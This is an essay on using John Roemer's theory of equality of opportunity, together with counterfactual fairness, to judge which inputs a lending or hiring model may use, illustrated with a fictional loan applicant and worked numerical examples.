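# Effort and circumstance in fairness audits: using Roemer's theory of equal opportunity to judge a model's inputs

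## Roemer's theory, counterfactual fairness and the question an audit leaves open

Equality of opportunity is the principle that people may end up with unequal shares of something valuable, such as income or a good job, as long as each of them had a fair chance at it. Philosophers and economists disagree about what makes a chance fair, and John Roemer, an economist at Yale, gave one of the more exact answers. On his theory, inequality is acceptable when it comes from people's effort and unacceptable when it comes from circumstances for which society doesn't hold them responsible. Roemer was thinking of government decisions about school budgets and health spending, but an auditor can apply the same theory to a bank's loan model or an employer's screening software.

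A lender's model has just rejected Dana, a fictional applicant. She has 13 years of schooling and earns 34,000 dollars a year, and both figures helped push her score below the cut-off. Her parents left school early and had no money for college. She enrolled anyway, but quit after a year against everyone's advice, and later turned down a better-paid job to stay near her friends. Her schooling and income therefore reflect both her upbringing and her choices. Which of these influences may the model count against her?

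The lender might answer "all of it", because income and schooling predict repayment whatever produced them. That may be sound banking, but it's an answer about accuracy. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, doubt that anyone can split a record like Dana's into a chosen part and an inherited part. They imagine a child in a circus family who has a gift for acrobatics and likes to practise. The parents notice and give the child more training, and the child responds by practising harder. The resulting skill comes from both the family and the child's own work.

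### Roemer's five words

Roemer builds his theory from five terms. The *objective* is the good for which opportunities are to be equal, which for Dana is the loan. A *circumstance* is a feature of a person or their surroundings for which society does not hold them responsible, such as race or their parents' schooling. A *type* is the group of people with the same circumstances. *Effort* is anything that raises a person's chance of getting the objective and for which society holds them responsible. It includes prudence, saving and staying enrolled as well as hard work. The *policy* is the rule that affects who gets the objective, which in an audit is the model together with its decision threshold.

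Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, combines circumstances C, effort e and policy φ in a function u(C, e, φ), which gives the level of the objective that a person reaches. Equalizing opportunity means choosing the φ that makes the result depend, as far as possible, only on e. In his first example, the objective is earning power, the circumstance is the parents' social and economic status, effort is years of school attended, and the policy is what the state spends per pupil. Under the right budget, children from different backgrounds who stayed in school equally long later earn the same wages on average. The state would probably spend more in poor neighborhoods.

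Roemer points out that years of schooling also depend on circumstance, because children in badly funded schools leave earlier. He therefore measures effort by a person's rank within their type, which means comparing Dana's 13 years of schooling only with those of people who grew up as she did.

An auditor can't tell from a list of who got loans and who didn't whether opportunities were equal, because a fair rule and an unfair one could produce the same list. The auditor also needs to know how outcomes vary with effort within each type. Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, insists that anyone applying the theory needs more than correlations. They need a causal account, drawn from social science, of how the circumstances produce differences in the objective.

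### From Rawls to Roemer

Roemer's theory came out of a long argument about the place of personal responsibility in egalitarianism. Roemer and Trannoy (2013), in *Equality of opportunity*, trace that argument to John Rawls. In 1971 Rawls argued that the luck of birth, including talent and family, is morally arbitrary, and that just institutions give the worst-off group as much as possible of the "primary goods", the things anyone needs whatever their plans in life. In his view, people are responsible for what they then make of those goods.

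In 1981, Ronald Dworkin drew the line differently, holding people responsible for their preferences but not for their resources, which include inborn talents and handicaps. Someone with a taste for champagne therefore has no claim to extra money. To work out what people with poor natural resources should get, Dworkin imagined souls before birth who know their preferences but not their endowments, and who buy insurance against bad luck.

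Roemer and Trannoy show that this scheme can give less to the person it was meant to help. In their example, Andrea turns money into well-being twice as efficiently as Bob, who has a handicap. Two souls, each with an even chance of becoming either person, trade insurance. If they are only moderately averse to risk, they shift wealth toward the life in which it produces more well-being, so Andrea gets two-thirds of the total and Bob gets one-third. With stronger risk aversion the result reverses, but a theory of justice shouldn't have to rely on the souls being that risk-averse.

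In 1989 Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen each tried to repair the position. Arneson proposed equal opportunity for welfare, under which people may fare differently if they chose differently. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) agreed about choice but thought welfare too narrow, because a cheerful man who can't walk should still get a wheelchair. His target was "involuntary disadvantage", meaning any disadvantage that doesn't appropriately reflect the person's own choices. He also rejected Dworkin's line between preferences and resources. Suppose someone grows up poor, struggles in an underfunded school and comes to dislike education, even to take pride in disliking it. On Roemer and Trannoy's reading, Dworkin would presumably hold that person responsible for the low wage that follows, and Cohen would not. If that's why Dana quit college, the lender's use of her schooling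 looks worse on Cohen's view than on Dworkin's.

Rawls wrote that better endowed people are more likely to strive, and that rewarding desert is impracticable because nobody can discount for their good fortune. Cohen objected that not knowing how much of a person's effort deserves reward is a poor reason to reward none of it. He seems right, but he had no procedure for working out how much to reward either.

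Roemer set out a procedure in a 1993 article and then a 1998 book. The article called its approach pragmatic, and Roemer has since explained that this means the planner uses the theory of responsibility their society already holds, rather than bringing a moral theory of their own. Roemer and Trannoy describe responsibility as a parameter that each society sets, with different settings giving different theories of equal opportunity. An auditor can therefore apply the theory without first solving the problem of free will, but can't use it to show that a society's views on responsibility are wrong.

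### Three versions of equal opportunity

Roemer's is one version among several, and they would treat Dana differently.

*Formal* equality of opportunity asks the decision-maker to judge applicants only on their relevant qualifications. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* usually calls this "meritocratic" and uses "formal" for weaker views, on which it's enough that nobody faces a legal bar or outright discrimination.) A lender satisfies it by ignoring race and sex and by checking that its score is equally accurate for every group. It doesn't have to consider how Dana came to have 13 years of schooling. The standard objection comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who described a society that opens its warrior class to anyone strong enough. Only the children of the rich get in, because only they have had enough to eat. Arif Khan and colleagues add that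 the disadvantage compounds. An applicant with weak credit gets an expensive loan, is likelier to default on it, and comes to the next lender with a worse record.

Rawls's version, fair equality of opportunity, applies earlier in people's lives. Those with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects "regardless of their social class of origin". This mainly concerns schools and families' circumstances, and by the time Dana applies for a loan it's too late for most of what it requires. It also largely takes ambition as given, even though class affects how hard people are prepared to try, as critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy point out.

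The *luck-egalitarian* version of equal opportunity is the most demanding. It allows only responsible choices to justify inequality, which rules out parents, talent and bad luck as justifications. Dworkin, Arneson, Cohen and Roemer all belong to this family, and Roemer's ranking by type is the form that someone can compute.

Arif Khan and colleagues object on practical grounds that a bank needs borrowers who will repay, and customers who would have repaid had they grown up elsewhere are no use to it. Roemer partly agrees. He thinks equal opportunity should govern early schooling entirely, that medical schools should weigh it along with merit, and that surgeons' board exams should test merit alone, because a bad surgeon harms patients almost at once. Lending is hard to place among these cases because a loan can be the start of someone's opportunities, as a school place is, but a default can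 hurt both the lender and the borrower within months.

### What a causal audit measures

A fairness audit examines whether a decision system treats people fairly. United States law gives auditors two concepts to start from. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral rule that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. Both concern a short list of protected attributes, which generally doesn't include parents' education.

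To find out how a protected attribute affects a decision, an auditor needs a picture of what causes what. A structural causal model provides one: a set of equations stating how each variable arises from its causes and an unobserved background term. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, used such models to define a standard for individual decisions. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had their protected attribute been different, with the effects on their other features followed through. In symbols:

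$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

Here Ŷ is the model's output, a is the person's real value of the protected attribute A, and x is their other features. The subscript on Ŷ is the value the auditor sets A to, leaving the person's background terms unchanged. Both sides condition on the real a and x because those are the evidence about who the person is. Only the right-hand side then changes A to a′. The equality must hold for every output y and every value a′ that A can take.

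Some invented numbers show how it works. Let A be 1 for members of a favored group and 0 for everyone else, including Dana, and suppose that:

- years of schooling = 12 + 2A + a background term
- income in thousands = 6 + 2 × schooling + another background term
- score = schooling + income, and the lender approves anyone who reaches 50

Dana scores 13 + 34 = 47. The audit takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues call abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the background terms from the facts. People in Dana's group average 12 years of schooling and she has 13, so her schooling term is 1; the income equation gives 32 for someone with her schooling and she earns 34, so her income term is 2. Action sets A to 1. Prediction runs the equations again with her background terms unchanged. Schooling comes out at 15, income at 38 and the score at 53, and the lender approves the loan.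 The decision isn't counterfactually fair to Dana. (In realistic models the facts don't pin the background terms down exactly, and the auditor works with a range of likely values.)

An attribute-swap test gives the opposite result. It changes only the protected attribute, or a signal of it such as a name. If Dana's file listed a different group, it would still show 13 years and 34,000 dollars, so the score would still be 47 and the model would pass. Any model that doesn't use the attribute as an input will pass a test that swaps only the attribute.

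People confuse counterfactual fairness with a swap test. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains counterfactual fairness as getting the same loan decision whatever one's race or gender "provided all other attributes remain constant", which describes a swap test. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what doesn't causally depend on the attribute. Schooling and income depend on it in Dana's equations, so they have to change too. Another survey, *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), is closer to the definition when it compares the actual world with a "properly defined" counterfactual one. Swap tests are still worth running because they need no causal model and can catch an employer who reacts to the name on a résumé. But as Kusner and colleagues note, randomizing names intervenes on the perception of race, which is one part of how race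 affects a person's life.

Deleting the protected attribute can even make a model less fair. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices on car color alone overcharges them. If it adds race to a linear model alongside color, the model can subtract the part of the color preference unrelated to driving, and the prices become counterfactually fair.

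Kusner and colleagues also tried the idea on survey data covering 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They built one predictor of first-year grades that used race and sex and another that left both out, then compared each predictor's output on data generated with the students' actual and altered attributes. Changing race shifted both sets of predictions, but less for the predictor that left out race and sex. Changing sex made little difference, because sex was only weakly linked to test scores and earlier grades. Their two counterfactually fair predictors were somewhat less accurate, with typical errors of 0.918 and 0.929, against 0.873 and 0.894 for the first two. The comparison assumed a causal model in which a hidden quantity, "knowledge", is independent of race and sex and affects all the grades and scores, so it demonstrates the method but is weak evidence about law schools.

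Effects on individuals matter, even though group averages are much easier to estimate, because an average can hide discrimination. Kusner and colleagues point out that a model could discriminate strongly against half the people in a group and strongly in favor of the other half, and the average effect would be zero.

### What the audit can't settle

Some of the uncertainty is about facts. Dana's equations assume that she would have had the same extra year of schooling and the same extra 2,000 dollars in the other group. Suppose instead that being above average in one group doesn't predict where a person would have stood in the other. Then, in the favored group, her expected schooling is 14 years, her expected income is 34,000 dollars, and her expected score is 48, which is still a rejection. Both sets of equations fit the same records, because nobody observes Dana in both groups. Ricardo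 Silva, one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, works through the general case in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) and shows that even an experiment can't always distinguish such models.

The other difficulty is about values, so better data wouldn't remove it. Counterfactual fairness takes the list of protected attributes as given, and Silva calls the choice of attributes a value judgement that nobody should leave to an automated procedure. Anything that isn't on the list and doesn't depend on an attribute that is counts as background, which the model may use freely. If the list contains only race, Dana's background terms include her decision to quit college, but they may also include the part of her parents' poverty that race doesn't explain, so they aren't the same as effort in Roemer's sense. A lender could score her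 on those terms alone, pass the audit, and still mark her down for her parents' poverty.

Dana's score rises by six points when her group changes, and all six come through schooling, two directly and four through its effect on income. Causal researchers call schooling a mediator here, because a circumstance affects the decision through it. Dana and the lender can agree on every equation and still disagree about the loan, since the lender may argue that staying in school is a person's own responsibility, and Dana may reply that people in her group get two years less schooling because their schools are worse.

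Dana is right under the basic definition, which counts every route from the protected attribute as unfair. Later variants let the auditor exempt some routes by declaring certain mediators acceptable, but the auditor must justify that choice. Silva acknowledges that the strict reading has drawbacks. He describes a business owner who is more likely to default because of prejudice in the local community. Although the prejudice is unjust, the risk is real, and approving the loan may leave the owner in debt. Silva would like governments, charities or banks with tax incentives to carry more of that risk, which changing the model cannot achieve.

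A causal audit can show that Dana's group membership affects the lender's decision through her schooling, and by how many points. Whether the lender may count those points against her depends on how much of a person's schooling society treats as their own doing, and the audit's equations have no variable for that.

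## Deciding what counts as a circumstance

How much of Dana's schooling the auditor attributes to her own effort depends on which facts about her count as circumstances, because the auditor compares her with people who share them. If race is the only circumstance, her type includes everyone of her race, including surgeons' children, and 13 years of schooling looks ordinary. If the auditor adds parents' income, her type shrinks to people of her race who also grew up poor, and 13 years may look like an achievement. The auditor has to choose the circumstances before measuring anything, and repayment data can't show which ones to include.

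### Three tests of responsibility

Cohen asks whether a person could have avoided a disadvantage or could overcome it now. Someone who could have avoided it has no claim to compensation. Someone who couldn't have avoided it but could overcome it can usually ask only for help overcoming it. Arneson also uses choice to decide what counts as a circumstance. By this test, the poverty of Dana's parents is a circumstance. Her decision to quit college mostly isn't, since people advised her to stay and she apparently could have.

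It's hard to know where the list of circumstances should end, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* describes how luck affects the results of people's actions, the situations they act in, the kind of people they are and the earlier causes of what they do. For example, children may become more motivated because they grew up in a stimulating home, which they didn't choose. Thomas Nagel wrote that once we add up all this luck, the area of life free of it seems to shrink "to an extensionless point". Arneson's *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice* counts a tendency to persevere among the things some people are lucky to be born with, along with wealth, charm and intelligence. If an auditor counted perseverance as a circumstance, there would be little left to count as effort.

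Cohen replies that choice comes in degrees. The more relevant information people had when they chose, the less they can complain about the result. He accepts that political philosophers may be stuck with the problem of free will and calls that "tough luck". That's a reasonable position for a philosopher, but an auditor sorting people into types has to either count each feature as a circumstance or leave it out.

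Dworkin separates preferences from resources but makes an exception for cravings, which are tastes people wish they didn't have. His test is therefore whether people identify with their preferences. If Dana is glad she stayed near her friends, she is responsible for the lower income that followed, however she came to care so much about them.

Cohen thinks that whether people identify with their tastes matters only as evidence of whether they chose them. Some people never reflect on their cravings enough to disown them, and it would be unfair to refuse them help for that reason. Others love a kind of music that is expensive to hear, and regret the expense but not the love. Cohen also asks whether Dworkin would feel as much sympathy for a man with a musical craving after learning that a wise teacher had warned him not to cultivate it. Dworkin presumably wouldn't, even though the man disowns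 the craving just as firmly in either case. The argument is strong because the warning changes only how far the man chose his taste.

Roemer sets this dispute aside. He defers to society's own view of responsibility, so the auditor has to find out what that view is. He expects it to change as social science shows how circumstances cause behavior, and a society may come to hold people responsible for fewer of their actions.

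### Where the lists differ

Here is how the three tests would probably classify five features that a lender or employer might come across.

| Feature | Could the person have avoided it? | Do they identify with it? | Does society hold them responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Circumstance | Circumstance | Circumstance |
| Parental income | Circumstance | Circumstance | Circumstance |
| Native talent | Circumstance | Circumstance | Disputed |
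| Neighborhood | Circumstance in childhood; later, depends on whether they could have moved | Circumstance, unless living there is their preference | Circumstance in childhood; unclear later |
| Taste for risky work | Depends on how they came to have it | Their responsibility, unless it is a craving | Probably their responsibility |

Sex and parental income are easy to classify as circumstances, but talent is harder because theorists and the public may disagree about it. Cohen and Dworkin both treat talent as luck, and Roemer lists IQ as a circumstance in one of his examples. However, *Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre, 2023) notes that people commonly regard cognitive skills as an important part of merit. An auditor who follows public opinion might therefore have to leave talent off the list of circumstances, which would make an employer's aptitude test look much fairer than it does under the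 theorists' lists.

Neighborhood is hard to classify because one column in the data can describe two things. Dana still lives where she grew up. Her postal code records where she spent her childhood, which is a circumstance on any of the three tests. It also records where she lives now, which partly reflects her decision to turn down a job and stay near her friends. That decision counts as a choice on Cohen's test and as a preference she identifies with on Dworkin's.

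Suppose a man leaves a salaried job for risky work crewing a fishing boat. His income now varies from month to month, so the lender's model gives him a lower score. Dworkin would hold him responsible because, as Roemer and Trannoy point out, Dworkin's scheme holds people responsible for their preferences about risk in particular. Cohen observes that although people always choose which career to pursue, they don't always choose which one they prefer, and that this may limit their responsibility for pursuing an expensive one. If the man comes from four generations of fishermen, Cohen has some reason to excuse him and Dworkin has none. The public would probably side with Dworkin, because earlier research that Andre cites found that people associate merit with taking risks as well as with working hard.

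Even a freely chosen taste can turn out badly through luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Arneson's case of a woman who cultivates a love of driving while gas is cheap, then faces a steep price rise that she neither chose nor could have predicted. Similarly, if a fisherman's fuel doubles in price, an auditor using Cohen's test could hold him responsible for going to sea and still treat part of his lost income as a circumstance.

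### Childhood and school grades

Roemer thinks people aren't responsible for what they do before an age of moral consent, which falls somewhere in adolescence. He uses 16 as his example. Both nature and nurture are circumstances for a child, so effort in his sense doesn't exist before that age. If a researcher had a complete biography of someone up to 16, Roemer would treat all of it as a circumstance, including everything the child did.

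An employer's model may use grades that applicants earned at 15. On Roemer's view these grades are entirely circumstance, including whatever came from evenings spent revising, because the applicants were under 16, although most people would say the grades partly reflect how hard each pupil worked. About ten of Dana's 13 years of schooling came before she turned 16, so only her work in the last three could count as effort.

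The employer might not have to delete the grades. An auditor could use them to define types, comparing 30-year-olds with others who had similar records at 16. But an employer that hires people straight from school has little except circumstances to judge them by. Roemer also mentions a more gradual version, in which children become increasingly responsible until about 18. Under that version, grades earned at 17 would count partly as effort.

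Roemer anticipates the complaint that adults will end up responsible for very little, since a person's record at 16 may severely limit what they can achieve by 30. He would keep the age at 16 and compensate children much earlier, through early-childhood education and paid parental leave, so that nearly all of them reach 16 with good skills. Where that hasn't worked, he wants policy to compensate the adults, and he admits that the implications are "quite radical".

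An employer can't go back and provide the early education. Roemer considers a similar problem in medicine, where a critic might say that admitting more disadvantaged students to medical school will eventually produce worse surgeons. He regards this as an empirical claim. If it proved true, he would conclude that the injustice must be repaired before medical school. An auditor could draw the same conclusion about a hiring model, but only with evidence that adjusting for applicants' school records leads to worse hires.

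Roemer may not be able to keep both this rule and his deference to society. Many adults blame a 15-year-old for not studying, and Andre lists laziness at school among the choices for which people are commonly held responsible in public debate. If that is the society's settled view, Roemer's method requires an auditor to count some of the grade as effort, which his argument about children rules out.

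### Causes that don't excuse

Roemer is a compatibilist, which means he thinks people can be responsible for their actions even if everything they think and do corresponds to a physical state of the brain. He generally holds people responsible for what they appear to have decided by calm, conscious thought, though he grants that someone may eventually explain those decisions by circumstances outside the person's control.

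While Roemer was working on a study of equal opportunity in several countries, a collaborator suggested using brain scans from their data set as circumstances. Roemer strongly opposed the idea. If every action has an associated brain state, responsible actions have one too, so finding the brain state isn't enough to decide whether to excuse the action. He would use scans to excuse people only if he had a causal theory of how they come to act as they do.

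The same reasoning applies to the behavioral data that lenders can buy. If people who use their phones late at night miss more payments, that correlation alone doesn't make late-night phone use a circumstance. The auditor would have to explain how something outside the borrowers' control, such as being able to find work only on night shifts, causes both the phone use and the missed payments. Otherwise, an auditor with enough data could excuse almost any choice by finding something that correlates with it.

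### How many types the data can support

Each circumstance on the list multiplies the number of types. In Roemer's own example, the researcher chooses race, sex and a rural or urban background, with two values each, and parental income and IQ, with four levels each. The number of types is

$$2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 4 \times 4 = 128$$

In a population of about a million, each type then has about 8,000 members on average, which is enough to show how incomes vary within the type.

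Few lenders have a million applicants. With 20,000, the same list gives about 156 people per type, and adding ten kinds of neighborhood lowers the average to about 16. Some types would contain almost nobody. Roemer nevertheless recommends including every circumstance that researchers can measure, because the effects of any omitted circumstance are attributed to effort. Sweden's national register allows more than a thousand types, which he describes as virtually unique. He thinks no developing country has the data for a fine division. Private companies' application forms usually don't include questions about applicants' parents, so an auditor may have data on only two or three of the circumstances on a long list.

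### The law's list is different

Discrimination law leaves out some circumstances, so an audit that used only legally protected attributes might be simpler but would be incomplete. In the United States, the main federal employment statute covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and the law on credit adds marital status, age and income from public assistance. Of the five circumstances in Roemer's example, these laws cover only race and sex. Neither law covers parental income, and few countries protect it.

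The law also protects religion, which the philosophers' tests might leave out. Religion is a conviction, and most believers identify with it, so Dworkin's test holds them responsible for it. Cohen reaches a similar result after amending his own test to ask what people would choose if they could. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a believer whose faith makes him feel guilty wouldn't choose to be free of the guilt, so Cohen doesn't regard the guilt as bad luck. Yet the law bars lenders from rejecting people for their religion, for reasons, such as protecting freedom of worship, that have little to do with whether people chose their beliefs.

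An auditor therefore needs both lists, since a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Roemer's terms at least help us identify what people disagree about when they argue over the lists. In the American debate over affirmative action, some critics say that universities should allocate places on predicted merit, and so object to equal opportunity itself. Others say that the relevant disadvantage is poverty, not race. Roemer points out that this second group accepts equal opportunity and disputes only the list of circumstances, and he reports that many universities have moved in their direction.

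### What the public thinks about effort

An auditor who follows society's view of responsibility needs to know what that view is. Andre ran a series of experiments with about 9,000 Americans to test whether people make allowances when circumstances have affected how hard someone works.

In the main experiment, 653 participants decided how to divide earnings between two online workers who had collected email addresses. A lottery gave one worker 50 cents per task and the other 10 cents. In the control condition, the workers learned their rates only after finishing, so both chose how much to do on equal terms. In the treatment condition, they knew their rates from the start, which discouraged the worker on 10 cents. Workers in this condition completed an average of 16.8 tasks when paid 50 cents and 5.0 when paid 10 cents. Each participant judged the same seven divisions of work, ranging from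 one worker doing everything to the other doing everything, plus the pair's real result.

Without redistribution, the low-paid worker would have received an average of 31.9% of the money across the seven cases. Participants gave him 44.1% in the control condition, so they clearly thought it unfair for the lottery to decide his pay. In the treatment condition, where the lottery had also discouraged him from working, they gave him 43.6%. An allowance for discouragement would have raised his share, but the difference was −0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 0.8), so Andre could rule out all but a tiny allowance. Across this experiment and two variants, with 2,409 people in total, the estimated effect was 0.0.

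Participants knew that pay affects effort. They guessed that the higher rate would make workers do 3.46 times as many tasks, and the true figure was 3.33. Reminding another group of the effect just before they divided the money made no difference.

People did change their minds when they knew what the particular worker would have done. In a further experiment with 945 people, some learned that the low-paid worker had committed to doing as much as the other worker if he got the higher rate. They gave him 9.7 percentage points more than participants who learned that he wouldn't have worked any harder. But Andre estimates that 40% of Americans reward the work a person actually did, while 28% reward what the person would have done in equal circumstances. Another 16% leave the original earnings alone, and 15% always split the money equally.

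These were small sums for short online tasks, but Andre found the same pattern in stories about more familiar situations. In one, a Black employee doesn't work hard for a promotion that his employer's racism has already put out of reach. Although 81% of participants thought the discrimination unfair, 96% thought the unequal outcome fair.

This is a problem for Roemer's pragmatic answer. The participants treated the piece rate as a circumstance and corrected for its direct effect on pay, but not for its effect on effort. The purpose of ranking people within their types is to make that second correction. An auditor who followed the participants on both points would take the list of circumstances from the public and then compare Dana's 13 years of schooling with everyone else's.

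Roemer could answer that people who reject the direct effect of a circumstance are committed to rejecting its indirect effect too, even if they don't notice. Andre mentions this argument and also the objection that a worker shouldn't be paid for work he would have done but didn't. Roemer's argument seems more consistent, but an auditor who relies on it is correcting public opinion instead of deferring to it. Deferring to public opinion may be enough to justify a list of circumstances, but ranking within types needs its own moral argument, and an auditor who uses it should say so.

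The experiments also suggest that a causal audit may have trouble persuading people. Participants ignored the average effect of circumstances and responded only to firm evidence about one man. An audit can't provide such evidence about Dana, because its estimate of the schooling she would have had in another group depends on equations that the records can't confirm.

### Asking people about their lives

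Some egalitarians think nobody should conduct these inquiries. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) argues that such theories require "demeaning and intrusive judgments" about people's capacity for responsibility. She describes a smoker with lung cancer who started smoking as a soldier. Before paying for his treatment, the state would have to decide whether he should have resisted more firmly, given the stress of combat, the pressure from his friends and his later chances to quit. She adds that such a system encourages people to present themselves as helpless. Norman Daniels, whom Roemer quotes second-hand, also calls tests of responsibility intrusive and demeaning.

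Cohen had already joked about an official from the Ministry of Equality who calls to ask whether you are unusually happy. He thought this kind of intrusion was a reason to limit how far the state pursues equality, not a sign that the state was trying to equalize the wrong thing.

Roemer replies with an example about a health ministry. In his imaginary country, rich people get cancer, poor people get both cancer and tuberculosis, and healthier living reduces the risk of each disease. The ministry wants life expectancy to depend less on wealth, and it can decide how much to spend on treating each disease while still requiring doctors to give the same treatment to everyone who arrives with the same illness at the same stage. Doctors never have to ask how patients live or what they earn. If the ministry needs such details, Roemer says, it can collect them from a small random sample and use an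 experiment to find out which treatments are best and how much the private information is worth.

Much of this carries over to audits, because an auditor is also judging a rule rather than an individual. A lender could ask a random sample of applicants about their parents' income and schooling, with their consent, and give the answers only to the auditor, not to Dana's loan officer. But rejected applicants may have little reason to reply, and a long list of circumstances leaves few answers per type in a small sample. With Roemer's 128 types, 2,000 answers would average about 16 per type. An auditor who wants to protect privacy may have to settle for fewer types.

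The reply works less well once the lender has to fix the model. Suppose the audit finds that the model penalizes people for having poor parents. The lender can drop an input or change its weight for everybody, which is like changing the budget for tuberculosis. But to score each applicant relative to their own type, the lender has to know every applicant's type, so Dana would have to fill in a form about her childhood to get a loan.

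Sampling also doesn't answer the charge that the inquiry is demeaning. In a note on Roemer's smoking example, Anderson considers two smokers with lung cancer, one who smoked for eight years and one for 25, each the median for people of their sex, race, class and occupation. Roemer would give them equal help with the costs. Anderson objects to the state expecting different standards of responsible behavior from different classes of citizens. Under Roemer's ranking, Dana avoids the soldier's interrogation, since nobody has to decide whether she should have shown more resolve. But the ranking does this by applying a lower standard of schooling to people who grew up as she did, which Anderson finds insulting however few people the auditor questions.

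## Measuring effort by rank among people in like circumstances

Roemer could have avoided Anderson's complaint by holding everyone to one standard, so that Dana's 13 years of schooling would count as 13 years whoever her parents were. He rejects raw effort as the measure because types differ in how effort is distributed among their members. Even with equal funding, he expects pupils in a rich suburb and a poor district to stay in school for different lengths of time. No single pupil produced that difference, so he treats the distribution of effort as a characteristic of the type and holds no member responsible for it.

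His example has two types. In the advantaged type, people's effort spreads evenly between 1 and 2, so every level in that range is equally common. In the disadvantaged type it spreads evenly between 0.25 and 1.25. Now take one person from each type whose effort is 1.25. A person's rank is their distance from the bottom of their type's range, divided by the width of the range:

$$\text{advantaged: } \frac{1.25-1}{2-1}=25\% \qquad \text{disadvantaged: } \frac{1.25-0.25}{1.25-0.25}=100\%$$

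Roemer concludes that the first person did not try very hard, because three-quarters of the advantaged type did more, and that the second did, because nobody in the disadvantaged type did more. By the same method, an effort of 0.75 in the disadvantaged type matches 1.5 in the advantaged type, because each is the median for its type. The gap between the types is 0.75 at every rank, and Roemer attributes all of it to circumstances.

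The earlier equations gave the favored group two more years of schooling on average than Dana's group. If the spread around the average is the same in both groups, the person at Dana's rank in the favored group has 15 years, the same figure the causal audit gave her.

Measuring effort by rank attributes all of the gap between types to circumstances. Roemer says only that circumstances determine people's beliefs and preferences "to a large extent", which by itself might justify removing only a large part of the gap. The reason for removing all of it is that individual quirks average out in a type with thousands of members, so a lasting difference between two types probably comes from something their members share. In a later example, Roemer imagines Jack, a white man from an advantaged background, and Jill, a Black woman from a disadvantaged one, who are each at the 60th percentile of their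 type's incomes. He says they have tried equally hard, even though Jack may have studied for many more hours, as long as we can explain why Jill's circumstances made studying harder.

Suppose an auditor mistakenly counts taking evening classes as a circumstance. People who take them probably work harder than people who don't, and ranking each group separately would erase that difference in effort, even though it came from the students' own choices.

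### The rule

Write $v^t(p,\varphi)$ for the level of the objective that people at rank p in type t reach under policy φ. Ideally, v would be the same for every type at each rank. Usually no policy can achieve that, and making everyone equally badly off would be pointless, so Roemer aims for the highest attainable minimum. For people at one rank, the best policy is

$$\varphi_p=\arg\max_{\varphi}\ \min_t\ v^t(p,\varphi)$$

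In words, look at the people at rank p in every type, find the type where they do worst, and choose the policy that makes that worst result as good as possible. The policy that suits people at the 10th percentile may not suit those at the 90th, though, so Roemer averages the worst results over all ranks and maximizes the average:

$$\varphi^{EOp}=\arg\max_{\varphi}\int_0^1 \min_t\ v^t(p,\varphi)\,dp$$

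He mentions other compromises, such as maximizing the average result of the worst-off type, and has no strong preference among them.

An invented example shows how this differs from judging people on raw effort. Suppose Roemer's two types are equally large and grants don't change how hard anyone works. Income in thousands is 20 times effort plus a state grant, and the state can spend an average of 10 per person. If everyone gets 10, people of either type whose effort is 1.25 end up with 35, so by raw effort there is nothing to correct. But at every rank, the disadvantaged person has 15 less than the advantaged person at the same rank. Roemer's rule gives 17.5 to each disadvantaged person and 2.5 to each advantaged one, and incomes then run from 22.5 to 42.5 in both types. If the state could spend only 5 per person, the rule would give all of it to the disadvantaged type, who would still be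 5 behind at every rank.

The results can be drastic. Roemer and the economist Julian Betts used the rule to divide school funding among young American men, grouped by how long their better educated parent had spent in school. Jenkins reports in *Effort as Responsibility* that the least advantaged group would get $5,360 per pupil and the most advantaged $1,110.

A utilitarian planner, who maximizes the average result, would usually choose differently. In Roemer and Trannoy's example of the imaginary health ministry whose poor citizens get both cancer and tuberculosis, the ministry would achieve the highest average life expectancy by spending $1,915 on each case of cancer and $10,571 on each case of tuberculosis. Under Roemer's rule, it would spend $686 and $13,027 instead. Rich people would then outlive poor people at the same rank by less than a year, and people of both types would still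 live longer if they lived more healthily.

### Reading effort from results

All this assumes that someone can observe effort, and lenders and employers mostly can't. Even Dana's years of schooling are only part of what she did to improve her chances. Roemer has a way around the problem. Because the members of a type also face the same policy, he attributes any difference in their results to effort. Someone who earns more than 60% of their type is therefore at the 60th percentile for effort too. If $G^t_\varphi$ gives the share of type t whose results are at or below a given level, then

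$$G^t_\varphi\big(v^t(p,\varphi)\big)=p$$

and the planner can apply the rule knowing only how results vary within each type under each policy. The method needs three assumptions:

1. A person's rank within their type measures how hard they tried.
2. Among people of the same type under the same policy, only effort makes results differ.
3. More effort leads to a better result, other things being equal.

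Roemer defends the third assumption as part of what he means by effort. An economist might object that work is unpleasant, so people who work more hours could end up with less well-being. Roemer answers that effort here means industriousness, not hours, and that industrious people end up better off than lazy people in otherwise similar positions. Effort can have many components, such as saving, studying and turning up on time, if they combine into one index that raises the result. He also excludes useless effort, so if Dana had spent a year earning a certificate that no employer recognizes, that year wouldn't count.

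The second assumption is much harder to believe, since the method counts the effects of omitted circumstances as effort. Roemer calls it politically conservative because it attributes a lot to effort and little to circumstance. His policies therefore compensate disadvantaged people less than they would with a full list of circumstances.

Luck is a problem too, and Roemer concedes in a footnote that the method is "wanting in not distinguishing between luck and effort". A clerk who is promoted because a rival happened to move away rises within his type and appears to have tried harder. Roemer later advises measuring more circumstances, but application forms are unlikely to record events like a rival's move.

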